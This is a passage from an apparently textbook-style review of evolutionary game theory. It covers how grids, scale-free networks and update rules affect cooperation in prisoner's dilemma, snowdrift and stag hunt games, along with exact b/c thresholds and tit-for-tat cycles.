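The reply also reported results that depend on the edges of clusters. Cooperators can die out even while earning more on average than defectors, because the high scores deep inside a cluster don't help at its border, where the few defectors who touch cooperators do very well. But if cells near low-scoring players sometimes stay empty, defectors tend to empty the cells around them, and cooperators move in. Cooperation then survives even with m = 1 and very large T.

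Nowak co-wrote the original paper, the reply and the later account of both, so independent checks are useful. Those described below support the reply's main point, that timing usually makes little difference. They also confirm that the result Huberman and Glance attacked, a stable 32% of cooperators at high temptation, depends on simultaneous updating.

### Changing one assumption at a time

That 32% depends on other assumptions besides timing. In *Robustness and fragility*, a chapter of a programming textbook, Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Sandholm (2024) ran the model on an 81×81 grid with T = 1.85 and 90% initial cooperators, and changed other features as well. "Noise" here is the mutation probability.

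| Change to the model | Long-run share of cooperators |
|---|---|
| None | about 32% |
| Noise of 0.04 | about 15% |
| Noise of 0.05 | about 3% |
| No self-play | none |
| Players update in sequence | none |
| Mutual defection pays 0.1 instead of 0 | none |
| T = 1.3, with noise of 0.05 and the other three changes together | over 50% |

At noise of 0.05, random choices alone would make 2.5% of the players cooperate, so almost none of the original effect remains. The figure for 0.04 describes runs in which the two strategies coexist. With low noise, the population can also stay in a state where nearly everyone defects, and it may take an extremely long time to move between the two states. For the rows without self-play and with the higher payoff for mutual defection, a few small clusters of cooperators can survive if cooperation is very common at the start, but a little noise removes them.

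The border calculation explains several of these rows. Without self-play, a cooperator on a straight border earns 5 and the defector facing it earns 5.55. With self-play and a payoff of 0.1 for mutual defection, they earn 6 and 6.15. Cooperators can no longer advance in either case. When T = 1.3, even with both changes made together, the cooperator earns 5 and the defector 4.4. This margin leaves some room for noise and uneven timing.

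The row for mutual defection is probably the most damaging to the original claim, because a payoff of 0.1 makes the game a true prisoner's dilemma. The timing row is nearly as damaging. The chapter cites work by Mukherji and colleagues showing that cooperation disappears in this setting if only about 15% of the players are out of sync with the rest. The last row is good evidence that grids can support cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma without these special assumptions, but only when the temptation to defect is modest.

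### When a grid reduces cooperation

The snowdrift game, also called Hawk-Dove or Chicken, differs from the prisoner's dilemma only in that S is higher than P. In the story behind the name, two drivers are stuck on either side of a snowdrift. Each would prefer that the other shovel, but would rather shovel alone than stay stuck. This makes it a coexistence game. With R = 1 and P = 0, the share of cooperators in a well-mixed population settles at S/(S + T − 1).

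In 2004 Hauert and Doebeli found that a grid often reduces cooperation in the snowdrift game, although one would expect it to help cooperators at least as much as in the prisoner's dilemma. They set S = 2 − T, so that the share of cooperators in a well-mixed population is 2 − T. On the grid, the share was higher than this at low T and lower at medium and high T. They attributed the reduction to snowdrift payoffs, which stop clusters of cooperators from growing. Simulations on the EvoLudo website show cooperators forming thin filaments in the snowdrift game instead of compact blocks, because a player does better by doing the opposite of its neighbours.

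Killingback and Doebeli had reported in 1996 that a grid leads to fewer hawks, and so to more cooperation. But Hauert (2002), in *Effects of Space in 2×2 Games*, simulated a wide range of two-player games and found that a grid generally reduced cooperation in games where the two strategies coexist. The grid helped cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, but only over a small range of payoffs. With four neighbours and no self-play, the corner of a cluster of cooperators can grow under the copy-the-best rule if T < 2 + 2S, which in the donation game means b > 4c. When players instead chose among their neighbours' strategies with probability proportional to score, cooperators could hardly persist in the prisoner's dilemma.

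Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009), in *Evolutionary game theory: Temporal and spatial effects beyond replicator dynamics*, traced the disagreement over the snowdrift game to the update rule. Killingback and Doebeli had used copy-the-best, as had Nowak and May. Hauert and Doebeli had used what Roca and colleagues call the replicator rule, in which a player looks at one random neighbour and, if that neighbour earned more, copies it with probability proportional to the difference in payoff. In a large well-mixed population, this rule reproduces the replicator equation. Roca and colleagues ran both games under both rules. For the snowdrift game with S = 2 − T, the grid helped cooperation up to T ≈ 1.7 under copy-the-best, but only up to T ≈ 1.15 under the replicator rule. Between those values, the grid hurt cooperation under the replicator rule.

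They also argue against the explanation based on payoffs. The prisoner's dilemma and the snowdrift game meet at S = 0, where full defection is the only stable outcome in both, so a small move across that line should not suddenly change how clusters behave. This seems right about the contradiction between the papers, but Hauert and Doebeli's basic finding still holds, since a grid does reduce cooperation in the snowdrift game over most of the range under one rule and at high T under the other.

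### Networks with hubs

Everyone on a grid has the same number of neighbours, but in many real networks a few people have far more links than the rest. A *scale-free network* is an extreme case, in which the share of players with k links falls only as a power of k, so some players, called hubs, have very many links. The usual way to build one is the Barabási–Albert method, in which players join one at a time and prefer to link to those who already have many links.

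Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts (2006), in *Evolutionary dynamics of social dilemmas in structured heterogeneous populations*, simulated 10,000 players on several kinds of network. They varied T from 0 to 2 and S from −1 to 1, which covers the prisoner's dilemma, the snowdrift game and the *stag hunt*, a coordination game whose better outcome is mutual cooperation. Cooperation increased in all three games as the number of links per player became more unequal. On Barabási–Albert networks, cooperators drove out defectors throughout the snowdrift range. They did less well on networks with the same distribution of links but random connections, probably because the oldest hubs in a Barabási–Albert network link to each other and can therefore form a cluster of cooperators. A negative S reduced cooperation more than a high T did. The results were similar for populations of 100 to 100,000 players.

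Cooperators with many links can have an advantage in these simulations because players add up their payoffs from all their links. Suppose R = 1, T = 1.5 and S = P = 0. A cooperator with 50 links, half of them to cooperators, earns 25, while a defector with four links, all to cooperators, earns 6. Neighbours therefore tend to copy the cooperator. If players compare average payoffs per link, the cooperator has 0.5 and the defector 1.5, so neighbours tend to copy the defector instead.

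A hub that defects at first earns more than one that cooperates. But its neighbours copy it, and a defector surrounded by defectors earns nothing. Neighbours also copy a cooperating hub, so its earnings rise. Szolnoki, Perc and Danku (2007), in *Towards effective payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma game on scale-free networks*, describe a run in which cooperating hubs overcame defecting ones one after another. The last defecting hub switched after about 16,000 generations, its followers soon copied it, and the level of cooperation jumped.

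To see how much summing matters, Szolnoki and colleagues gave each player the score

αP + (1 − α)P/k,

where P is the player's total payoff and k its number of links. At α = 1 players compare totals, and at α = 0 they compare averages. The networks had 5,000 to 50,000 players with four links on average, and each result is an average over 10 to 30 networks. With totals, cooperators dominated for every T between 1 and 2. As α fell, cooperation declined steadily. With averages it was practically extinct above T = 1.2, much as on a regular grid.

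Their other measurements show how the advantage disappears. Cooperators held most of the hubs until α was very close to 0, so they needed only a slight benefit from having more links. But at low α they kept losing hubs to defectors and winning them back, and a hub that keeps changing its strategy cannot spread cooperation to its neighbours. Strategies flowed from players with many links to players with few at every positive α tested, and the flow reversed only at α = 0.

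Maciejewski, Fu and Hauert (2014), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Populations with Heterogenous Structures*, likewise report that averaging payoffs can remove the whole advantage of networks where players have unequal numbers of links, but makes no difference where everyone has the same number. *Invasion of cooperation in scale-free networks* (2014) starts with a few cooperators and finds that, as the average number of links rises, cooperation decreases with summed payoffs and increases with averaged ones. The choice between summing and averaging therefore makes the most difference in sparse networks. Szolnoki and colleagues' simulations used quite sparse networks, with four links per player.

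Neither summing nor averaging payoffs is correct in general. If each link brings in extra food, an animal with more links may well have more offspring, so summing is reasonable. If people have limited time to divide among their contacts, averaging may be more realistic. *Social Dilemmas and Cooperation in Complex Networks* points out that summing also makes the outcome change when the same constant is added to every payoff. On a grid or in a well-mixed population, adding a constant makes no difference under the Fermi or replicator rule. On a network with hubs, subtracting 1 from every payoff in the example above takes 50 from the hub and 4 from the defector, leaving them with −25 and 2. The hub is now the worse one to copy, although the incentives in each game are the same. Setting P = 0 for convenience is therefore a substantive assumption that a link between two defectors is worth the same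 as no link.

*Evolutionary Games on Networks and Payoff Invariance Under Replicator Dynamics* (2009) tests a third scoring scheme alongside the usual two. This scheme gives results somewhat like those for summed payoffs, but boosts cooperation less. Even with summed payoffs, mutations at the hubs of a scale-free network can disrupt cooperation. *Social Dilemmas and Cooperation in Complex Networks* reports that the population usually recovers from mutations, but that when they hit the hubs, a sizable number of runs had not returned to the original state by the end of the simulation.

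Inequality of links is also not enough to predict the level of cooperation on a real network. In *Mesoscopic Structure Conditions the Emergence of Cooperation on Social Networks*, Lozano, Arenas and Sánchez (2008) simulated the prisoner's dilemma on two networks built from real social data and found very different levels of cooperation. The networks' overall statistics did not readily explain the difference. The researchers attribute it to how the networks divide into communities, and artificial networks with similar communities behaved in much the same way.

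### Which results survive a change of rule

Most of the studies above use one or two update rules and a few networks. Roca and colleagues compared many combinations of rules and networks over the same range of games. The range has four regions, which are the stag hunt, the snowdrift game, the prisoner's dilemma and Harmony, a game in which cooperation wins anyway. They used 10,000 players, 10,000 time steps and 100 runs for each setting.

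Two features of networks affected the results. The first is *clustering*, the extent to which a player's neighbours are also neighbours of each other. A grid with four neighbours per player has no triangles of mutual neighbours, and under the replicator rule it gave nearly the same results as a random network with four links per player. A grid with eight neighbours per player has many triangles, and its results differed clearly from those of a random network with eight links per player. Small-world networks, which keep the triangles but add some long-distance links, behaved like the grid. The second is inequality in the number of links per player, again with summed payoffs.

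| | Clustering, replicator rule | Clustering, copy-the-best | Unequal links, replicator rule | Unequal links, copy-the-best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | more cooperation | more | slightly more | less |
| Snowdrift | less | more, except at high T | more | more |
| Prisoner's dilemma | hardly any effect | more | slightly more | most at moderate inequality |

Under both rules, clustering increases cooperation in the stag hunt, and unequal links increase it in the snowdrift game. Roca and colleagues report that other rules with some randomness in whom players copy, including a version of the Moran process, give results similar to the replicator rule's.

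Clustering has opposite effects in the stag hunt and the snowdrift game because it preserves the pockets where cooperators happen to be common at the start. In the stag hunt, cooperation gives the higher payoff once enough neighbours cooperate, so defectors around a dense pocket switch to cooperation. In the snowdrift game, defection gives the higher payoff when too many neighbours cooperate, so some of the cooperators in a dense pocket switch to defection. Hubs instead stop the constant switching between strategies that is typical of the snowdrift game on a grid, and they tend to settle on cooperation. This requires a cooperator to earn something from every neighbour, including defectors, so S must be positive. That would explain why the benefit of hubs is much weaker and less reliable in the prisoner's dilemma.

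The prisoner's dilemma, which started this line of research, gives the least robust results. Nowak and May found a large effect under copy-the-best, but it mostly disappears under the replicator rule. Cooperators can still persist on a grid when the temptation to defect is low, but how low it has to be depends on the rule.

Because copy-the-best is deterministic, one suitable small cluster of cooperators, such as a 3×2 block on a grid where each player has eight neighbours, can spread across the whole population in the stag hunt. A large random population almost always contains such a block, so the initial number of cooperators hardly affects the outcome, whereas it does under the replicator rule. Copy-the-best is also sensitive to exact ties. With no self-play and S = P = 0, Roca and colleagues found that the level of cooperation at exactly T = 1.4 differed sharply from the levels at 1.3999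 and 1.4001. At T = 1.4, a defector with five cooperating neighbours earns 7, the same as a cooperator with seven. A researcher who simulated only round values of T could easily mistake the result at such a point for a general one.

Roca and colleagues mostly agree with Nowak about timing. Under the replicator rule, simultaneous and one-at-a-time updating gave virtually identical results. Under copy-the-best, the results differed mainly in one region, largely snowdrift games with S below about 0.3 and T above 5/3. This region includes the game that Huberman and Glance chose. Hauert had also found that timing made little difference. Roca and colleagues present their work as refuting Hauert on the importance of the update rule, but Hauert's claim of robustness was about timing, and Hauert also reported that results moved closer to those of a well-mixed population as players' choices became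 more random.

Even the two robust effects depend on players imitating their neighbours and on payoffs strongly influencing that imitation. Roca and colleagues tried a *best-response* rule, under which a player works out which strategy would earn more against its current neighbours and, with some probability, adopts it. Nearly all the effects of network structure disappeared. The exception was the stag hunt on regular grids, where cooperation gained if fewer than half the players cooperated at the start and lost if more than half did. They then used the Fermi rule with payoffs of about 1 per game and lowered β from 10 to 0.01. At β = 10 the grid and the scale-free network had much the same effects as under the replicator rule, and these effects faded as β fell. Low β means weak selection, for which exact results can be proved, including the rule that cooperation spreads if b/c is greater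 than the number of neighbours k. The theorems and the most striking simulations therefore mostly describe different conditions.

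## Mathematical conditions for cooperation on networks

For some update rules, mathematicians have found conditions for cooperation that hold on whole classes of networks. Most of these results assume weak selection.

### What "selection favors cooperation" means

Suppose one player in a random position cooperates, everyone else defects, and nobody mutates. As in a well-mixed population, selection favors cooperation if it raises the cooperator's fixation probability above the neutral 1/N. On networks, theorists usually ask whether this happens when β is only slightly above zero. *The mathematical journey of spatial reciprocity* (Wang, Li and Szolnoki, 2026) reviews two decades of work based on this criterion.

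The criterion determines only whether selection raises or lowers a cooperator's chance of taking over, and the change can be small. For example, suppose 100 players on a ring play the donation game with their two neighbours, with b = 3 and c = 1. A player's fitness is 1 + βπ, where π is its average payoff from the two games and β = 0.01. Under death-birth updating, a random player dies and its neighbours compete for the empty place, with chances proportional to their fitness. A lone cooperator then takes over with a probability of about 1.2%, compared with 1% without selection. Selection therefore favors cooperation, although cooperation still dies out almost 99 times in 100.

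The difference matters more over the long run. *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure* (Allen, Lippner and colleagues, 2016) shows that in the donation game, weak selection raises a lone cooperator's chance of taking over above 1/N exactly when it lowers a lone defector's chance below 1/N. On the ring, a lone defector has about a 0.8% chance of taking over a population of cooperators. If mutations are rare and equally likely in both directions, the ring therefore spends about 61% of its time at full cooperation, compared with about 27% for a well-mixed population with the same payoffs.

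### Pair approximation and the rule b/c > k

The ring is easy to analyze because the descendants of one cooperator always form a single unbroken row. On most networks they break up into scattered clusters, with too many possible arrangements to list. *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs* (Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues, 2006) avoids listing them by using *pair approximation*, which tracks how often neighbours share a strategy and ignores all larger patterns. The approximation assumes a very large population in which every player has k neighbours and no two of a player's neighbours are neighbours of each other.

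Let x be the share of cooperators, q_CC the chance that a cooperator's neighbour cooperates, and q_CD the chance that a defector's neighbour cooperates. Any two of these determine the third, so it is enough to follow x and q_CC. For death-birth updating, the argument goes like this:

1. Without selection, x has no tendency to rise or fall. With weak selection it drifts at a speed proportional to β, which is very slow. But q_CC changes even without selection, because players inherit strategies from their neighbours. It therefore settles long before x has moved much.
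2. To see where it settles, count the pairs of neighbouring cooperators. When a cooperator's offspring replaces a defector, the network gains one pair with the parent and an average of (k − 1)q_CD pairs with the other neighbours. When a defector's offspring replaces a cooperator, the network loses an average of (k − 1)q_CC pairs. Without selection both replacements are equally common, so gains and losses balance when (k − 1)(q_CC − q_CD) = 1.
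3. Now let a place fall vacant between a cooperator and a defector. Its former occupant gave both of them the same benefit, so that benefit cancels out. From its k − 1 other neighbours the cooperator receives b(k − 1)q_CC, and it pays kc. The defector receives b(k − 1)q_CD and pays nothing. By step 2, the cooperator is ahead by b − kc.

Selection therefore favours cooperation if b/c > k. In step 3 the cooperator has, on average, one more cooperating neighbour than its rival, and the benefit from that extra neighbour must exceed the cost of helping all k neighbours.

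Once q_CC depends only on x, the population's state is a single number that drifts and fluctuates. Ohtsuki and colleagues' general formula for its fate becomes quite simple in the donation game. If cooperators start with a share y, they take over with probability

y + (βN/2) × y(1 − y)(b − kc),

when players add up their payoffs and β is very small. The first term is the neutral value, and the sign of b − kc decides whether selection adds to it or subtracts from it.

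Ohtsuki and colleagues tested the rule on rings, grids, random networks and scale-free networks of 100 and 500 players, using a million runs for each estimate. When the fixation probability is near 1%, this gives a standard error of about 0.01 percentage points, small enough to detect the effects of weak selection. In these simulations b/c had to exceed k, but exceeding it slightly was not always enough. The rule fit better with 500 players than with 100, and fit worst on networks where the number of neighbours varied around an average of about ten. The rule implies that cooperation should be easier when people have fewer contacts, and experimenters have since tested this prediction.

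### Why birth-death updating gives no such benefit

Birth-death updating reverses the order. A player reproduces with probability proportional to its fitness, and its offspring replaces a random neighbour. The order hardly matters in a well-mixed population, but on a network it can determine whether cooperation can succeed.

Take a ring with a long row of cooperators next to a long row of defectors, and add up each player's payoffs from its two neighbours:

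| | inner cooperator | edge cooperator | edge defector | inner defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff | 2b − 2c | b − 2c | b | 0 |
| With b = 3, c = 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

Under death-birth updating, the border moves only when an edge player dies. If the edge defector dies, the edge cooperator, with a payoff of 1, competes for the empty place with the inner defector, whose payoff is 0. If the edge cooperator dies, the inner cooperator, with a payoff of 4, competes with the edge defector, whose payoff is 3. The cooperator's payoff exceeds the defector's by b − 2c in both contests, so cooperators tend to gain ground when b/c > 2, which matches the rule for k = 2.

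Under birth-death updating, the border moves only when an edge player's offspring lands on the other side. The edge defector earns 3 and the edge cooperator 1, so defectors tend to spread. Raising b doesn't help cooperators, because each edge player has one cooperating neighbour and the payoff gap is always 2c. The edge cooperator gives its benefit to the player it competes with. In a death-birth contest, the rivals are two places apart, so the cooperator's benefit doesn't reach its rival.

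Chen, McAvoy and Nowak (2016), in *Fixation Probabilities for Any Configuration of Two Strategies on Regular Graphs*, extend the negative result by showing that birth-death updating never favors cooperation, whatever the starting arrangement, if all players have the same number of neighbours and selection is weak. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations*, note that pairwise comparison cannot favor cooperation on such networks either. The Fermi rule is of this kind, and it fails because a player compares its payoff directly with a neighbour's. Ohtsuki and colleagues also tried an intermediate rule, in which a player either keeps its own strategy or imitates a neighbour, with chances proportional to fitness. This rule favors cooperation if b/c > k + 2. The condition is stricter than under death-birth updating because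 defectors bordering cooperators do well and so tend to keep defecting.

These are results about players who always cooperate or always defect. Ohtsuki and colleagues also derived a condition for any two strategies under death-birth updating, which makes it possible to put TFT and ALLD on a network. If R is what TFT earns against itself, S what it earns against ALLD, T what ALLD earns against TFT and P what ALLD earns against itself, selection favors a lone TFT player when

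(k + 1)²R + (2k² − 2k − 1)S > (k² − k + 1)T + (2k² + k − 1)P.

With the usual payoffs and four neighbours, this holds if the game lasts more than 1.5 rounds, compared with three in a large well-mixed population. Under birth-death updating, the threshold is 2.7 rounds, so the network still helps TFT a little, although it does not help unconditional cooperators.

### Between the two rules

A real population's update rule is not known in advance, and recent work treats death-birth and birth-death updating as two ends of a range. Brewster, Huang and colleagues (2025) study populations in which each step is death-birth with probability p and birth-death otherwise, in *Mixed updating in structured populations*. They credit Zukewich and colleagues (2013) with the condition for cooperation when everyone has k neighbours, b/c > k/p.

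The ring shows where this comes from. Death-birth steps give cooperators a lead of b − 2c at the border, and birth-death steps give them −2c. If a fraction p of the steps are death-birth, the average lead is p(b − 2c) − (1 − p)2c = pb − 2c, which is positive when b/c > 2/p. With four neighbours, b must be more than 8 times c if the two kinds of step are equally common, and more than 40 times c if only one step in ten is death-birth.

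Brewster and colleagues' own results are about neutral mutants and mutants with a fixed fitness advantage, not games, but they show how much the order of events matters even without payoffs. One of their cases is the star, in which a central player has links to all the others and the others have no further links. Their formulas give these chances that a neutral mutant takes over a star of ten players:

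| Mutant starts | death-birth | half of each | birth-death |
|---|---|---|---|
| at the centre | 50% | 10% | 1.2% |
| at an outer place | 5.6% | 10% | 11% |

Under death-birth updating, the central player fills every outer place that falls vacant. Under birth-death updating, the offspring of all nine outer players replace the central player, who therefore rarely lasts long. Brewster and colleagues prove that the neutral fixation probability, averaged over all starting places, is 1/N on every network and for every p, and that when p = 1/2 it is 1/N from each starting place. The usual benchmark of 1/N therefore depends on placing the first cooperator at random, unless p = 1/2 or every player has the same number of neighbours.

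Dew and Overton (2025), in *Understanding the rift between update rules in Evolutionary Graph Theory*, suggest that the rate of natural deaths might determine the mixture of birth-death and death-birth updating in nature. In their model, births and deaths are separate events. Sometimes an offspring lands on an occupied place and one of the two occupants then dies, which amounts to a birth-death step. When a player dies of natural causes instead, a neighbour's offspring fills the gap, which is a death-birth step. Without natural deaths, the model reduces to birth-death updating, and as the natural death rate rises, it approaches death-birth updating.

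Dew and Overton apply this to an old puzzle about star-shaped networks. A mutant with a fixed fitness advantage is more likely to take over a star than a well-mixed population under birth-death updating, but less likely to under death-birth updating. They calculate that a large star of N individuals switches from holding back such mutants to favouring them when the natural death rate falls below about 1/√N, on a scale where residents give birth at rate 1. For 10,000 individuals, that threshold is 0.01. Simulations of stars with 4 to 50 individuals agree with this, but the derivation assumes death rates well above 1/√N, so the threshold is better treated as an order of magnitude than as a strict limit. On this account, a large star-shaped population would almost always hold back advantageous mutants, because some natural deaths are bound to occur.

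This is a step forward because birth and death rates are measurable, while an update rule is hard to observe. Dew and Overton did not study cooperation, but if the same mixture applies to games, a population with few natural deaths has a small p, and cooperation would need a very large benefit under the k/p condition.

### An exact method for any network

Pair approximation requires everyone to have the same number of neighbours, and it ignores loops in the network. Allen and colleagues removed both restrictions by tracing strategies backward in time. Without selection, each player got its strategy from a random neighbour, who in turn got it from a random neighbour, and so on, so a player's line of descent is a random walk on the network. Two such walks eventually meet at a common ancestor, and the expected number of steps this takes is the *coalescence time* of the two players. It equals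 the expected total time that the two players spend using different strategies before one strategy takes over, so it measures how well the network keeps cooperators together.

Wang and colleagues divide the method into three steps. Here they are for the donation game under death-birth updating, with a ring of N players as the network:

1. **Write the condition for success under the update rule.** Rivals for a vacant place are two links apart, so a cooperator must on average earn more than a player at the end of a random two-link walk from it.
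2. **Insert the payoffs.** Let t_n be the average coalescence time for the two ends of a random walk of n links. The rival spends a time t_2 defecting while the cooperator pays, which saves it ct_2. But the cooperator's neighbours share its strategy for longer than the rival's neighbours do, which brings the cooperator an extra b(t_3 − t_1). Selection therefore favors cooperation when b(t_3 − t_1) > ct_2. If t_3 is greater than t_1, this means b/c > t_2/(t_3 − t_1).
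3. **Solve for the coalescence times on the network.** Each pair of players gives one linear equation. Its coalescence time is 1 plus the average coalescence time after one of the two walkers has taken a random step, and it is zero once they meet. On a ring, the solution for players d links apart is d(N − d). A two-link walk ends where it began half of the time and two places away otherwise, so t_2 = N − 2. In the same way, t_1 = N − 1 and t_3 = 3N/2 − 3.

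The condition for the ring is therefore

b/c > (N − 2)/(N/2 − 2).

This is 2.04 for 100 players and 4 for six players. With four players the denominator is zero and no benefit is large enough.

If everyone has k neighbours, the same method gives a threshold of (N − 2)/(N/k − 2), which explains most of the mismatch in Ohtsuki and colleagues' simulations:

| Neighbours (k) | Threshold, N = 100 | Threshold, N = 500 |
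|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.04 | 2.01 |
| 4 | 4.26 | 4.05 |
| 8 | 9.33 | 8.23 |
| 10 | 12.25 | 10.38 |

Cooperation cannot win if each player has half the population or more as neighbours. The threshold depends only on the population size N and the number of neighbours k, so under weak selection a grid with eight neighbours per player has exactly the same threshold as a random network with the same N and k. Roca and colleagues' simulations with stronger selection, however, gave clearly different results for the two. In group games, clustering matters even under weak selection, and Wang and colleagues point out that pair approximation misses its effect.

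On irregular networks, the threshold is much harder to predict from the number of links. A star never favors cooperation in the donation game. Every walk of odd length from the centre ends at an outer player, and every such walk from an outer player ends at the centre, so t_3 = t_1. But if a single link joins the centres of two large stars, the threshold falls from infinity to 5/2. If the centres of many large stars are all linked to each other, it falls to 3/2, below the average of two links per player. Allen and colleagues also calculated the threshold for 1.3 million randomly generated networks of 100 to 150 players. Cooperation was possible on 71% of them, and the threshold was always above the average number of links. Some networks with identical lists of links per player had different thresholds, so even knowing how many links each player has is not enough to determine the threshold.

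Strong ties between pairs help cooperation the most. Suppose that in a large population each player has one partner with a link of weight w and k other neighbours with links of weight 1. The weights determine how often players meet and how likely they are to replace each other. The threshold for b/c is then (w + k)²/(w² + k). With eight ordinary neighbours, it is 9 if the partner's link also has weight 1 and 3 if it has weight 10. *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* (Allen, Lippner and Nowak, 2019) uses an "effective degree", or effective number of neighbours, similarly for all networks in which every player's links add up to the same total weight. People with hundreds of acquaintances but only a few close contacts may have a small effective number of neighbours, which would make the b/c condition less demanding than their number of acquaintances suggests.

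### What is left for simulation

These thresholds are exact only in the limit of weak selection. Allen and colleagues tested them under stronger selection by simulating four kinds of irregular network with 100 players, using 500,000 runs for each estimate. The thresholds remained accurate when cooperating reduced a player's fitness by 2.5%. Selection is this weak in some biological cases, but it is much stronger in models where players copy their best neighbour.

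Stronger selection can change which quantities are worth measuring. Wang and colleagues show a 100 × 100 grid under death-birth updating with T = 1.7, R = 1 and S = P = 0. At β = 0.01, the population drifts to a single strategy. At β = 0.1, cooperators and defectors persist side by side in shifting patterns. In the second case, people usually want to know what share of players cooperate and how the clusters form and move, which a fixation probability doesn't measure. Versions of pair approximation exist for strong selection, but they are not exact and do not give simple formulas. Allen and colleagues cite a proof that no efficient method can determine which strategy selection favors on every network at every β, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

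Even under weak selection, large networks are hard to solve exactly. The exact method needs an equation for each pair of players, or about 12.5 million equations for 5,000 players. Wang and colleagues report that this is about the largest population in published exact solutions, while a laptop can easily simulate a grid of 160,000. Their claim that a laptop runs out of memory at around a thousand players seems too pessimistic, because Allen and colleagues solved networks of 2,000 players on a 2011 laptop in two to five minutes with a fast approximate solver. Their largest case, a social network of 5,253 people from a long-running heart study in Framingham, Massachusetts, took about three and a half hours on a computing cluster. It gave a threshold of 7.96, compared with an average of 6.5 links per person. Networks where everyone has k neighbours avoid the problem, since the formula above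 works for any N.

Adapting the mathematics also takes longer than adapting a program. A new game requires repeating the second and third steps, and if payoffs depend on combinations of players' strategies, the method may need coalescence times for groups of three, which for 5,000 players would mean solving about 20 billion equations. A new update rule requires starting again from the first step. Theorists have nonetheless extended the method to networks that change over time and to games that change as people play them. Zhang and colleagues, for example, found that cooperation can win on a star network if interactions switch at random between the donation game and the snowdrift game, though they relied on simulation for strong selection.

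Theory can also show that simulations will finish in a reasonable time. Brewster and colleagues prove that with p = 1/2, a mutant with fixed fitness r > 1 that takes over a network does so in at most N⁵r/(r − 1) steps on average, whatever the network. Repeated runs can therefore estimate the mutant's fixation probability to any chosen accuracy in time polynomial in N. The bound is very loose, about 10¹¹ steps for 100 players and a 10% advantage, and it does not cover games, where a mutant's fitness depends on its neighbours.

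## Cycles among always cooperate, always defect and tit-for-tat

In the ten-round game, ALLC, the most harmless of the three strategies, lets defectors back into a population that would otherwise stay at TFT almost all the time. In a population of 50 under the Fermi rule with β = 0.1, the population then turns in one direction:

1. **ALLD to TFT.** A lone TFT player's strategy takes over with probability 7.6%, despite its slight initial disadvantage.
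2. **TFT to ALLC.** ALLC is a neutral mutant here, so it takes over with probability 1/50, or 2%.
3. **ALLC to ALLD.** A lone defector's strategy takes over with probability 87%.

Only the second step, from TFT to ALLC, can easily reverse, since TFT can also drift into a population of ALLC. Defectors have almost no chance of taking over a TFT population directly, so they need ALLC to spread first. Theorists call this two-step route an *indirect invasion*.

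Defectors can spread before ALLC has completely replaced TFT. If a share x of the population plays ALLC and the rest play TFT, a rare defector earns 14 + 36x, which is more than 30 when x exceeds 4/9.

### The 2005 model

Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005), in *Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection*, studied these three strategies in finite populations with mutation. In their model, each strategy mutates to either of the others with equal probability. They also charge TFT a *complexity cost* c, because a TFT player has to keep track of the opponent's last move. The payoffs are the usual ones except that S is 0.1, and each pair plays ten rounds:

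| | against ALLC | against ALLD | against TFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLC | 30 | 1 | 30 |
| ALLD | 50 | 10 | 14 |
| TFT | 30 − c | 9.1 − c | 30 − c |

ALLD is the only *strict equilibrium* in this game, meaning the only strategy that earns more against itself than any other strategy earns against it. If playing TFT carries any positive cost, ALLC earns more than TFT in a TFT population. The replicator equation without mutation therefore leads to universal defection. With a little mutation, an infinite population can still settle close to ALLD.

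The simulated finite populations instead cycled from ALLD to TFT to ALLC and back to ALLD. Imhof and colleagues found that the long-run average could be "entirely concentrated on TFT", although TFT is not a strict equilibrium.

### Solving for the share of time at each strategy

In the small-mutation limit, a chain with three states is enough to explain this. We write φ_DT for the chance that a single TFT mutant takes over a population of ALLD, and define the other five fixation probabilities in the same way. In the running example's program, a mutant picks each of the three strategies with probability 1/3, so the chance per step that a mutant appears and goes on to move the population from state i to state j is (μ/3)φ_ij.

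In the long run, the population must enter each state as often as it leaves it. For ALLC, this means

w_C (φ_CD + φ_CT) = w_D φ_DC + w_T φ_TC,

where w_C, w_D and w_T are proportional to the shares of time. The mutation rate cancels because it is the same for every move. Together with the matching equation for ALLD, this gives

- w_C = φ_DC φ_TC + φ_DC φ_TD + φ_TC φ_DT
- w_D = φ_TC φ_CD + φ_CD φ_TD + φ_TD φ_CT
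- w_T = φ_DC φ_CT + φ_CD φ_DT + φ_CT φ_DT.

Dividing each w by the sum of all three gives the actual shares. Each product in a state's w corresponds to one way the other two states can lead to that state. For example, the first term of w_D combines a move from TFT to ALLC with a move from ALLC to ALLD.

In the running example, where TFT has no cost, φ_DC and φ_TD are practically zero, and φ_TC and φ_CT are both 1/N. The shares then simplify to

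ALLC : ALLD : TFT = 1/φ_CD : 1/φ_DT : N + 1/φ_CD.

With 50 players, the population spends 78% of its time at tit-for-tat, 20% at always defect and 2% at always cooperate, a ratio of 51.1 : 13.2 : 1.1.

These numbers reflect how slowly the population leaves each state. On average, it takes 13 TFT mutants to end a period of ALLD and 50 ALLC mutants to end a period of TFT. A period of ALLC usually ends with the first ALLD mutant. At μ = 0.00001, a mutant of any given kind appears about every 300,000 steps, so TFT lasts about 15 million steps on average, ALLD about 4 million and ALLC about 340,000. The population stays longer at TFT than at ALLD, even though TFT fails the classical stability test and ALLD passes it.

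### Population size, rounds, cost and mutation

The same calculation at other population sizes, still with β = 0.1, gives:

| Players | ALLC | ALLD | TFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.3% | 30.2% | 63.5% |
| 50 | 1.8% | 20.1% | 78.2% |
| 100 | 0.9% | 18.2% | 80.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 55.0% | 44.9% |
| 10,000 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Tit-for-tat does best at intermediate population sizes. In a population of N tit-for-tat players, an average of N always-cooperate mutants arise before one takes over by drift, so a larger population stays at tit-for-tat longer. But tit-for-tat earns more than always defect only once it has about N/17 players, and the chance of reaching that number by luck falls exponentially with N once N is large.

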